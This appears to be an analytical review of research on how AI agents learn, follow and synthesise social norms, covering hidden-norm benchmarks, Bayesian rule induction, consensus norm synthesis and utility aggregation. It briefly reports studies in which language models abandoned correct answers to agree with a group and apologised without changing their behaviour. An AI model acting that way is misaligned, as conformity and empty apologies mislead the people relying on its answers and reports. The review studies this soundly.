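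In both studies, silly rules are useful because they help agents find out who punishes or give them practice at punishing. The orchard experiments have no punishment, so neither benefit can arise there.

Silly rules might still help if agents could learn from them how law-abiding the others are in general. A neighbour that refuses to move while facing east may also be likely to leave your apples alone. But the orchard agents keep a separate belief about each norm, so learning about one doesn't change what they believe about another. The model shows one way silly rules could arise, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say, but it doesn't show that the rules do any good.

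It does show how such rules could become permanent. The built-in penalty for violations gives agents a reason to comply with any prohibition they are certain of, and their compliance keeps other agents certain of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let agents leave a group whose rules no longer benefit them, but an orchard agent never considers whether a norm is worth having.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they follow. This could easily go wrong, because an agent that drops every norm that leaves it worse off will start with the ban on foreign apples. To tell that ban from the one on facing east, it would have to predict what would happen to everybody if everybody stopped complying, which is much harder.

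Removing the built-in cost of violations might not solve the problem either. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have no such cost and learn from punishment instead, but some groups still settled on the blue berries, which nobody preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues also point out that human norms can preserve inefficient economic systems or discriminate unfairly against classes of people.

Even if a society keeps its silly rules, its agents should know which rules are silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that treats all enforced rules as equally important will cut back on all of them equally when it can't follow every one. It would do better to give up the silly ones first. The orchard agents can't do this, because every prohibition has the same violation cost. A designer could set a higher violation cost for the norms that matter, but can't identify those norms by watching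 the agents comply.

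## Can agents built on language models learn unstated norms?

The newcomer in the orchard can consider only the 68 norms on its list. An agent built on a large language model can describe almost any rule in words, so it needs no list, but it can still settle on the wrong rule. In just over half of its NormGym tests, the best model finished its task without breaking a hidden norm.

These tests measure normative competence, which is the ability to work out from interaction which behaviour a community enforces, and then act accordingly. General knowledge about norms isn't enough. A model that has read about queues can behave well in most post offices, but if the customers at one post office queue in a zigzag, it has to learn that from them.

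### A café with a hidden rule

Li and colleagues wrote 50 arbitrary norms for NormGym so that no model could simply recall the right one from its training. A newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, where five to nine other agents are going about their business. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. One norm from one of four families is in force:

- Access (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
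- Procedure (11 norms) limits how or when they may move. For example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- Coordination (16 norms) sets the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation (11 norms) shares out doors, seats and space. For example, agents in orange shirts sit at the top left and agents in green at the bottom left.

Agents are physically able to break the norm. If one does, a red cross visible to everyone marks it for one step, and it loses 20 points, as much as it earns for reaching both of its goals. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent being penalized. Throughout this 200-step phase, the newcomer keeps a written statement of what it thinks the norm is and how sure it is.

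Li and colleagues then freeze that statement and test the newcomer three times in the same café and three times in a new place, such as a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All | All, new place |
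|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Four small open-weight models (Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) scored 4% or less. The large models had little trouble with the errands themselves. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, and Sol's joint success more than doubled once Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of Sol's failures came from not knowing it. All of these models date from September 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the scores probably understate what the best current systems can do.

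The human score of 88% counts only the best result on each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that people can solve the tasks. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each of the four had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The average person may therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

### Learning from their own mistakes

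To see how the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written belief against the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps but little after that, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving crosses. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after other agents complied.

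In one run, Sol decided that agents must not come within six cells of anyone from another group while moving. It held this belief from step 40 to step 96, while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without drawing a red cross. Every real violation in NormGym draws one, so a single unpunished move should have refuted the rule. Sol gave it up only after one of its own moves drew a cross.

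This may be partly due to how the newcomer receives its evidence. In the appendix, the prompt reports the newcomer's own punishments in text, but shows other agents' punishments as crosses in a picture of the café. A model that reads text more reliably than pictures would then learn more from its own mistakes than from others'. Limited memory can't explain Sol's result, however. The prompt includes only the last ten steps, plus a few older ones that ended in punishment, but the other agents made about three contrary moves per step, so roughly 30 of them were in the prompt at any moment.

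In this respect, the models are more like the Q-learner, which has to be fined itself to learn, than the orchard newcomer, which learns by seeing which apples others leave alone.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. The best version was trained both to choose a permitted action and to judge whether another agent's move would break the norm. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 84%, but its joint success in the full test rose only from 0% to 13.7%, or seven tests out of 51, and it still hardly changed its beliefs after watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

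### Group chats

Models seem to learn more from other people's compliance when the norms are about conversation. Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, gave eight models the transcript of an invented group chat and asked each to write the next message. The chat's members follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step and no sympathy. The transcripts show members complying, and the model has only one turn, so it can't learn from a reprimand. The researchers also discarded any chat where a model complied without having seen the demonstrations.

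With no special instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a repeated pattern or norm, their scores rose to 81.6% and 84.2%. The hint barely changed GPT-5.5's score and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's. Gemini's scores may be less reliable because Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers.

Even so, the result is much higher than the 24% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in NormGym. The hint can't explain the gap, because the newcomer in NormGym is also asked what it thinks the norm is. The gap is probably due to the chat norms resembling ones the model met in training. It may only have to recognise which familiar norm applies, whereas in the café it has to work out a rule it has never seen and check that rule against movements on a grid.

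Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six models into live chats where other members react to breaches of a norm with anything from a direct complaint to mockery. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, the less often the model breached the norm afterwards (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open-weight models showed no such pattern.

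This correlation may reflect learning from others' compliance, but it could also arise from a model's usual style. If a norm suits that style, the model will break it late and seldom, and a late first breach leaves time for more demonstrations. Usual style matters a great deal in these chats. Across the six models, compliance was 99% where the group used informal address and 64% where it used formal address. However, the open-weight models have similar habits and showed no correlation, so some learning by the two stronger models remains the better explanation.

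### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

A newcomer often benefits from learning a group's norms, because people cooperate more readily with those who follow them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) builds this incentive into a debate. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joins two GPT-5 Nano agents to discuss 50 difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

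All 48 norms concern the form of a message. One requires an arrow symbol, another the word "klomble" at the end, and another "drendal" in place of every "and". A refusal shows that something in the message was wrong but not what, so it is less informative than a red cross on a particular move. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the debates go on.

In the simplest version, the newcomer gets a record of its last ten debates and nothing else. It rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They therefore added a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

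- Direct Edit shows the model past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with their patterns. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first summarises the norm in a sentence or two and then edits the message to fit.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the smallest rule that explains the difference.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what the newcomer believes and what each member seems to believe about the norm, and combines them into one hypothesis.

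All four designs helped, but how much they helped depended heavily on the model doing the editing. Averaged over the designs, messages followed the norm 69% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 Nano. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, at 61%. It is also the only one that doesn't involve inferring rules, which is some evidence against the idea that newcomers need to infer them.

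The type of norm mattered too. Messages complied 61% of the time with norms that only required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time with norms that required an exact count. Many of these failures are probably errors of execution, since a model can correctly infer that the word "true" must appear exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that a newcomer needs some architecture for norms. Differences between their prompts may be a simpler explanation. The memory-only newcomer's prompt doesn't mention a norm, and its instruction to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others won't engage points it towards persuasion. The modules' prompts instruct the model to look for a norm or to match the members' patterns. In the group chats, one sentence of this kind raised Claude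 Fable 5's score by 34 points. A fairer comparison would use a memory-only newcomer that had been told there was a hidden norm.

The Contrastive module's published editing prompt specifies plain text with "no special characters", but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. This conflict may be why the module failed completely on some norms and did very well on others.

### Copying habits along with the norm

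In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforces. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also happens to write in lower case. A newcomer that understands the norm should copy the smiley face and ignore the lower case.

The newcomers mostly copied both the norm and the members' habits. Modules that followed the norm better also copied more habits, although Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use the members' reactions, copied somewhat fewer. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning symbol, the Theory of Mind module found the norm but wrote a rule that also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

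Psychologists call copying unnecessary actions over-imitation, and children do it too. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children copy these actions because they take them for norms, and do so less when copying has a downside. To test whether models are as selective, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members lengthy habits, such as opening each answer with a sonnet. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Ignoring the sonnets would not have lowered its scores, so it seems to have used its words on them.

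The evidence is weaker for two of the claims built on these experiments. Many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm, but the measure counts a message as copying if it contains any of the habits. With three habits, each copied independently half the time, seven in eight messages would contain at least one. Direct Edit's copying doesn't show a failure to understand, because it is instructed to match whatever patterns it finds.

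NormGym appears to contradict these results. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight norms. It did worse on the other two, which both forbade using a particular door. On one of these, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

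One difference is the model, since Sol is far stronger than any model that ran the debate modules. Another is that Li and colleagues chose norms that Sol had already mastered. A learner is least likely to be distracted when the real rule is easy for it to find, so the test provides little evidence about the many norms that Sol found hard.

The two studies also measure different things. Joint success doesn't fall if the newcomer copies a harmless habit, since an agent that pauses after every move can still leave by the right door. Sol could have copied the pauses in every test and scored 100%. Even without planted habits, Li and colleagues found many superfluous rules in the models' final beliefs. Of the rules that Opus 5 wrote down, 43% were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several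 areas to keep out of. Adding such rules is close to over-imitation by the standard of the debate experiment.

Finally, the café makes it easier to discover that a habit is optional. A newcomer that moves twice in a row and gets no cross learns from its own experience that pausing isn't compulsory, which is how models learn best. In the debate, a newcomer that leaves out both the lightning symbol and the star is refused and can't tell which one it needed. It has to find the norm before it can leave out only the star and see that nobody minds. It could also compare the two members, who go on talking to each other despite their different habits, but that means learning from others' behaviour.

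### Letting a program check the rules

Sol's mistake with the 173 moves was failing to check a rule against the evidence, which an ordinary program can do. Several recent systems use a language model to suggest rules and a Bayesian procedure to estimate how probable each one is. None of this work concerns social norms, but the methods would apply to them fairly directly.

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) have a language model write each candidate rule as both an English sentence and a short Python program. Rules with shorter descriptions start with a higher probability. The system runs each program on the observations so far and raises the weight of the rules that fit. When a new observation arrives, the system drops rules with low weights, duplicates those with high weights and has the language model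 revise some of them.

They tested this on 250 puzzles in which people infer from a series of examples how a list of numbers changes. The language model alone did badly, but with only five suggestions at each step, the system's accuracy was much closer to people's than that of an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000 candidates.

In the café, such a system could turn Sol's rule about keeping six cells away into a program and run it on all its observations. The first unpunished move that broke the rule would all but eliminate it. Other agents' compliance would count automatically, because the program checks every observation, including any the language model misses. The orchard learner would also no longer depend on a fixed list of norms.

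It wouldn't remove the need for good suggestions, since a program can only check rules that the language model proposes. When only a few rules are being considered, early evidence can also have too much influence. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system reproduces a human mistake of this kind. After seeing 30, 31 and 33, people tend to guess "numbers around 30" and stick to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. In the related system in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), the language model also supplies the starting probabilities. This system was more accurate than a plain language-model agent, usually with fewer questions, but the poor calibration of those probabilities limited its accuracy.

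A society also restricts which experiments a learner can run. The Bayesian agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) keeps 25 candidate rules about arrangements of coloured blocks and asks about the arrangement that should best tell those rules apart. A wrong guess about blocks harms nobody, but in the café the most informative experiment is often something that may be forbidden. A newcomer would therefore have to weigh what it could learn against the offence it might cause.

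### When is a shared habit a norm?

So far, the experimenters have decided what the norm is. When language models develop common behaviour of their own, somebody has to judge whether it is a norm at all. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that definitions based on human psychology would miss norms that machines maintain in other ways. They propose three tests of behaviour instead:

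1. Does the behaviour become more uniform across the population?
2. If the agents lose the means to reward or punish one another, does the behaviour disappear?
3. If the population starts again under similar conditions, can it settle on something different?

Animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the only water source fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-frequency trading firms pressure one another to be fast, but they fail the third, because firms in every such market race towards the highest possible speed. Pricing algorithms in one simulation come closer to having norms. They punished price cuts with temporary price wars, and the prices they settled on differed from run to run.

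An internalised norm may survive the second test, so Anagnou and Salge also accept behaviour that the same community enforced in the past. NormGym's café would still fail, because its law-abiding agents are scripts that never consider a forbidden move and would comply even if nobody had ever punished anyone. Researchers can still use the café to test whether a newcomer learns a rule, but not to show how language models would maintain one.

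Conventions among language models sometimes pass all three tests. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents met in pairs, chose from ten names and earned points when their choices matched. Each population agreed on a name, and the name varied between populations. Flint and colleagues then studied larger populations, using simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from real models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, so the convention failed the third test. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A designer who sees small trial populations settle on different conventions therefore can't assume that large populations will too.

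Anagnou and Salge point out that the agents in such games care about matching because the prompt offers them points for it. Outside the laboratory there are no such points, and what agents act as if they care about will depend partly on their training. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which models abandoned correct answers to agree with a unanimous group, although the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. In another, most of the models conformed more when their votes were public. Disapproval might therefore influence such agents even without a penalty.

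Disapproval might also change only what agents say. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise and promise to change without acting differently, so they want researchers to measure actions. In the group chats with live reactions, Claude Opus 4.7 made amends after 84% of reprimands, the highest rate of the six models. But Jacniacki and Bilski count an apology as making amends, so that figure may overstate how often the model changed its behaviour.

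## How can several people's preferences become norms they all accept?

An agent that learns a group's norms perfectly still adopts whatever the group enforces, including silly rules. A device that serves people would do better to base its norms on what those people want. Serramia and colleagues imagine a shared device, such as a care robot in a nursing home's common room, that receives people's preferences from their phones when they come near. The device finds what everyone present agrees on and turns it into norms, and it can repeat this whenever somebody arrives or leaves.

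The method collects people's preferences about actions rather than about values such as privacy, because two people who both care about privacy may understand it differently.

### Preferences in context

Each preference concerns an action in a context, which is a description of a situation. One context generalises another if it covers every case the other covers. For example, "social gathering" generalises both "birthday" and "funeral", and people may approve of laughing at a birthday but not at a funeral. Contexts can be joined with "and" to make them more specific. The system has no "or", because a designer could then combine every rule into one long formula and count it as a single norm.

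Each person u has a preference profile p_u, which gives a number for each action a in each context c:

- 1 if the person finds the action appropriate there
- −1 if the person finds it inappropriate
- 0 if nobody knows what the person thinks

Profiles contain many zeros, since few people want to spend time setting preferences. A consensus can still exist, because approving of an action in a general context also counts as approving of it in more specific ones. A positive consensus exists in a given context when everyone approves of the action in that context or a more general one, and no objection blocks it. A negative consensus is defined the same way for disapproval.

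A consensus norm permits an action where there is a positive consensus and prohibits it where there is a negative one. The full set of norms has to meet three conditions:

1. Preference alignment: every norm rests on a consensus.
2. Maximal regulation: every consensus has a norm that covers it.
3. Minimality: no smaller set of norms regulates the same cases in the same way.

The second condition reverses Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's aim of constraining agents as little as possible. That aim made sense for agents with goals of their own, but a smart speaker has none, and its users mostly want it to do what they have asked. The third condition favours a few general norms over many special ones, which makes the rules easier to explain to people.

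### A meeting with Anna, Ben and Claire

In the paper's main example, three co-workers meet in a room with a smart assistant that can share data. Anna approves of sharing files but objects to sharing voice recordings, which are a kind of file. Ben approves of sharing files. Claire approves of sharing if the co-workers get a notification.

Anna contradicts herself if we take her literally, since "files" includes voice recordings. But people often talk like this, for instance by saying they would share something with their family but not with their father. The program therefore has to work out what such statements mean before it looks for agreement. It builds a preference graph, with a node for each context somebody mentioned and arrows showing which contexts generalise which. It then goes through the graph twice.

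The first pass, propagation, copies each preference from general contexts to more specific ones, except where the person has said otherwise. The program also adds a node for files that are not voice recordings. Ben's approval of "files" spreads to both kinds of file, but Anna's spreads only to the new node.

The second pass, cancellation, removes the contradictions. Anna objects to sharing some files, so the program deletes her approval of "files" as a whole and keeps her approval of the rest.

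| Context | As stated | After propagation | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Anna and Ben approve | Anna and Ben approve | Ben approves |
| Voice recordings | Anna objects | Ben approves, Anna objects | Ben approves, Anna objects |
| Files other than voice recordings | (not yet a node) | Anna and Ben approve | Anna and Ben approve |
| With notification | Claire approves | Claire approves | Claire approves |

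### The binary programme

The program now looks for contexts that together have everyone's approval. It considers only contexts that somebody approves and nobody objects to. Each has a variable x, which is 1 if the program selects the context and 0 if it doesn't. An optimisation problem whose variables can only be 0 or 1 is called a binary programme. For this meeting, the task is to minimise

x_f + 2x_vo + 2x_fnv + x_not

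*f* stands for files, *vo* for voice recordings, *fnv* for files other than voice recordings, and *not* for notification. Each variable's coefficient is one plus the number of candidate contexts that generalise it. Specific contexts add more to the total, so the program tends to select a few general ones.

The coverage constraints make sure that each person approves of at least one selected context:

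- Anna: x_fnv > 0
- Ben: x_f + x_fnv > 0
- Claire: x_not > 0

Two further constraints, x_f + x_vo ≤ 1 and x_f + x_fnv ≤ 1, stop the program from selecting both a context and one that generalises it.

Anna's constraint forces x_fnv to be 1, which also satisfies Ben's. Claire's constraint forces x_not to be 1. The other two variables stay at 0, and the total is 3. The resulting norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if the co-workers get a notification.

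The program looks for other agreements by adding the constraint x_fnv + x_not < 2, which rules out the solution it has just found. It finds none, because Anna and Claire still need both contexts. No context has three people against it, so there is no prohibition either, and voice recordings stay unregulated.

The variable x_vo is unnecessary. Anna's objection means that voice recordings are not a candidate under the paper's definition, and x_vo appears in none of the coverage constraints.

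The program finds unanimity among users' stated preferences, but it doesn't balance their interests. The sum it minimises counts contexts and doesn't measure what anybody gains or loses. The profiles also record only whether people approve, so Anna's objection counts the same whether she is mildly worried or could lose her job. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), which Serramia wrote with Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, presents a separate method for combining people's differing values into one compromise.

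### How hard is the search?

Finding a consensus is a version of the set cover problem, in which the task is to choose as few groups as possible from a list so that everyone is in at least one. Here, each group consists of the people who approve of a particular context. Set cover is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as NP-complete problems such as finding a useful social law.

The program could easily find some consensus by taking one unopposed context that each person approves and requiring all of those contexts at once. With five people, this could produce a permission with five conditions, which would seldom apply. It is harder to get everyone's approval with as few contexts as possible.

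Serramia and colleagues tested the program's speed on 4,200 synthetic preference graphs, each with 100 contexts and five users. They varied how many preferences they gave the program and how many contexts generalised others. On a 2018 laptop, the program found 179,296 consensuses in an average of 0.038 seconds each, and none took more than 0.9 seconds.

These times are per consensus, and one group of users can have many. The slowest graph had 7,612 consensuses, which would take nearly five minutes at the average speed. That is too slow for a robot that should respond as people walk in. The researchers argue that real cases wouldn't produce so many, and most of their graphs took almost no time.

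The slow cases had almost no generalisation between contexts and about 20% of preferences known. A rough calculation shows why. If approvals and objections are equally common, about 20 of the 100 contexts will have exactly one approver and no objector, or about four per person. Choosing one of these contexts for each of the five people gives 4⁵ = 1,024 different permissions, before counting any prohibitions. Minimality guarantees only that no shorter list would have the same effect, so a minimal list can still contain a thousand norms, too many to explain to the people in a meeting.

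The tests also provide little evidence about larger groups, because the researchers always used five users. Five users can form only 31 possible groups of approvers, so finding the smallest cover is never very hard. Finding it for a nursing home with 40 residents could be much harder. No people took part in the tests, which measured speed and not whether anyone would be happy with the norms.

Other ways of designing norms automatically run into similar limits. In *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) start from records of behaviour labelled good or bad. In one of their examples, heavy lorries sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street. Each record shows whether a vehicle is on the steep stretch, whether it is a lorry and whether it is going faster than 15 mph. The task is to find a norm that every bad journey violates and no good journey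 does. One such norm forbids lorries from exceeding 15 mph until they have left the steep stretch.

Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, both for prohibitions and for obligations. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle known to be NP-complete, in which each variable must be made true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true part. They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a set of good and bad records, so that a suitable norm exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. For prohibitions, choosing which states end the ban corresponds to choosing which variables are true. A fast method for finding norms would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly.

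Finding a set of several norms is also NP-complete, and so is finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm work. The latter problem matters when people have already accepted the existing norm. In this setting it can be hard to find even one suitable norm, whereas the hard part of the consensus problem is finding the most general one. These results apply to the worst cases, and many practical problems are much easier.

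### When silence counts as agreement

The program assumes that someone who approves of an action in general also approves of it in more specific contexts. Ben approved of sharing files and said nothing about voice recordings, so the program counts him as approving of sharing those too. Claire approved of sharing with notification and never mentioned files, and the program takes her approval to cover any kind of data. If the company starts storing payslips as files, the assistant may share them as long as it notifies people, because nobody at the meeting mentioned payslips.

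Earlier papers by the same researchers give reasons to doubt this assumption. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023) write in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* that users usually accept default settings to avoid the nuisance of choosing, even when the defaults aren't what they want. Asking people directly may not help much. Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) write in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* that it usually triggers automatic answers. Ben's approval of "files" could easily be an automatic answer.

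Both papers propose collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from those of similar people. It could fill in some of the zeros and might predict that Ben would object to sharing payslips. But a norm based on such predictions would rest partly on preferences people had not stated.

Someone who never fills in a profile blocks every norm. If Dan joins the meeting with a profile of zeros, no context can satisfy his coverage constraint, and the permission disappears. By contrast, someone who approves of "files" without thinking agrees to a great deal.

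The method can also miss an objection that someone has stated. Suppose Anna also objects to sharing anything after working hours. Neither "after hours" nor "files" is a more specific case of the other, so the graph has no arrow between them, and the program finds the same norm as before. The assistant may still share a file at eight in the evening if it sends a notification. The researchers intended to leave a preference unspecified when a person's approval and objection clash, but the graph includes only contexts that somebody has mentioned, and nobody has mentioned the combination of files and after hours. A designer could fix this by adding every unrelated objection to the norm as an exception, although each exception would make the norm apply less often.

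### What one objector can do

Suppose nine residents in the nursing home's common room approve of music and one wants quiet. There is no consensus, so the robot has neither a permission to play music nor a prohibition against it. Its behavior then depends on its default, which the method doesn't specify. If the robot plays music only with permission, the one objection is enough to prevent it. If it plays music unless there is a prohibition, neither the objection nor the approvals have any effect.

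Unanimity also becomes rarer as groups grow. If each resident independently has a 90% chance of approving of music, five residents will all approve 59% of the time, but 40 residents only about 1.5% of the time.

Serramia and colleagues accept that unanimity may be too strict with many users, but say a designer can relax the coverage constraints so that a norm needs only a certain number of people to approve it. This solves the problem with Dan, because the other three could then agree without him. But it doesn't help the nine residents who want music. The program still includes only contexts that nobody objects to, so it would leave out music in the common room however low the threshold was. To overrule the objector, the designer would also have to change which contexts the program includes.

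In the meeting room, a threshold has an odd effect. If two approvals out of three are enough, the program finds two permissions:

- Files other than voice recordings, even without notification (Anna and Ben approve)
- Any file, with notification (Ben and Claire approve)

The second permission includes voice recordings, so the assistant may now share them despite Anna's objection, because cancellation removed her approval of "files" without recording an objection to that category. If she had objected to sharing any files, "files" would not have been a candidate, and the program would have found no permission even though Ben and Claire still agreed. A person can therefore block a permission by objecting to the whole category, but may be outvoted if they object to only part of it.

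### Misreported preferences

This gives Anna a reason to exaggerate. If she minds sharing her voice recordings much more than sharing other files, she can protect the recordings by claiming to object to sharing files in general.

People can also gain by misreporting under the original unanimity rule. Suppose Claire is happy for the assistant to share files without telling her, but would slightly prefer a notification. If she reports that she approves of sharing files, the norm will permit sharing everything except voice recordings, with no notification. If she claims to approve only of sharing with notification, she gets a notification every time, assuming the assistant doesn't share without permission. Her profile can't record that she accepts one option but prefers another, so she has to overstate her preference to have any influence.

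Under the unanimity rule, nobody gains by lying on a single yes-or-no question, again if the assistant acts only with permission. Someone who wants the permission should say yes, and someone who doesn't can block it by saying no. The incentive to lie arises because people can attach conditions to their approval. If everyone at a meeting does what Claire did, the norm accumulates conditions until it hardly ever applies, and they may all be worse off than if they had been honest.

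Lying is even easier under the opposite default, where the assistant may do anything that no norm prohibits. A prohibition needs everyone's disapproval, so one person can block it by falsely claiming to approve of the action.

The paper doesn't protect against any of this. One approach to self-interested agents is norm-based mechanism design, in which the designer looks for norms that achieve their aim even when every agent does what is best for itself. Dell'Anna and colleagues summarise work on this by Bulling and Dastani, who ask when a norm achieves its aim in every Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Deciding whether such a norm exists belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe are much harder than NP-complete ones. Bulling and Dastani's approach also takes the agents' preferences as given, so it wouldn't by itself reveal that Claire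 had misreported hers.

### Several agreements in place of one

In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) consider groups whose members can mean opposite things by the same value. For some people, security means gun control, and for others it means being able to defend themselves with a gun, so a single consensus might represent nobody. The researchers suggest grouping people with similar views and finding a separate consensus for each group.

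They also warn that a consensus on values doesn't guarantee a consensus on decisions. They propose choosing the shared values that lead to decisions as close as possible to those each person's own values would lead to. The 2024 method largely avoids this problem by asking about actions from the start.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forms such groups. Each person has a score for every option under every value, a weight for each value and a limit on how far they will concede. The program links people whose views are close enough, then moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, but also back towards their own original view. Links form and break during this process. People who are still connected at the end, directly or through others, share one agreement. Within each group, the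 program maximises the sum of the members' utilities, so unlike the 2024 method it makes trade-offs.

The researchers tested this on survey data from 876 people about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The strictest limits on concessions produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits produced eight groups, then three, then one. With eight groups, one ranked supplying the rest of the Netherlands with sustainable energy first and another ranked it last, a conflict that a single agreement would have hidden.

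People's utilities were higher with several agreements than with one. This is not very surprising, since an agreement among similar people will usually be close to what each of them wants, and a group with only one member gets exactly what that person wants. The participants never said how far they would concede. The researchers set the same limits for everyone, based on how far apart people's views were.

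The limits may not protect people as well as intended. Each person's limit should apply to the distance between their original view and the final agreement, but the published rule for keeping links compares two people's current positions. If seven people stand in a line, one metre apart, and each is willing to move at most a metre and a half, neighbours are close enough to stay linked as everyone drifts towards the middle, but the two at the ends would have to move three metres to get there.

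Separate agreements are most useful where different groups can have different rules. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in different areas. A nursing home could perhaps do the same with a second common room, but in a single room the robot has to either play music or keep quiet for everyone.

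## How can norms be chosen when stakeholders disagree?

If nine residents want music and one wants quiet, a robot that waits for unanimity never gets a norm. To choose a norm without unanimity, a designer has to weigh what some residents gain against what another loses. This requires a number for how good each norm would be for each person, which economists call a utility, and a rule for combining the numbers. People can reasonably disagree about both, and different choices can produce opposite norms.

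### Three ways to combine utilities

Suppose the robot serves three residents, Eva, Finn and Gita, and can follow one of three norms.

| Norm | Eva | Finn | Gita | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: music all day | 9 | 8 | 1 | **18** | 1 | 72 |
| Y: music for one hour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
| Z: music until lunch | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 4 | **168** |

Under the utilitarian rule, the designer chooses X, the norm with the highest sum, although Gita gets almost nothing from it. Under maximin, the designer looks only at the worst-off person and chooses Y. Compared with Z, Y gives Gita 1 more, but Eva 2 less and Finn 1 less.

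A third option is to multiply the utilities to get the Nash product, which is highest for Z. The product is very sensitive to low utilities. Raising Gita's utility under X from 1 to 2 would double it, while raising Eva's from 9 to 10 would increase it by only a ninth. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) therefore places the product between the sum and maximin in how strongly it penalises inequality. It also criticises the sum for "fanaticism", because a small group with very strong opinions can outweigh everybody else.

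The sum and maximin are both hard to dismiss on formal grounds. *A Story of Consistency* (2023) proves that they satisfy the same four basic conditions, including respect for unanimity and equal treatment of everyone. In that analysis, they differ only in a further condition about consistency.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Now multiply all of Gita's numbers by ten.

| Norm | Eva | Finn | Gita | Sum | Lowest | Product |
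|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: music all day | 9 | 8 | 10 | 27 | **8** | 720 |
| Y: music for one hour | 5 | 5 | 50 | **60** | 5 | 1,250 |
| Z: music until lunch | 7 | 6 | 40 | 53 | 6 | **1,680** |

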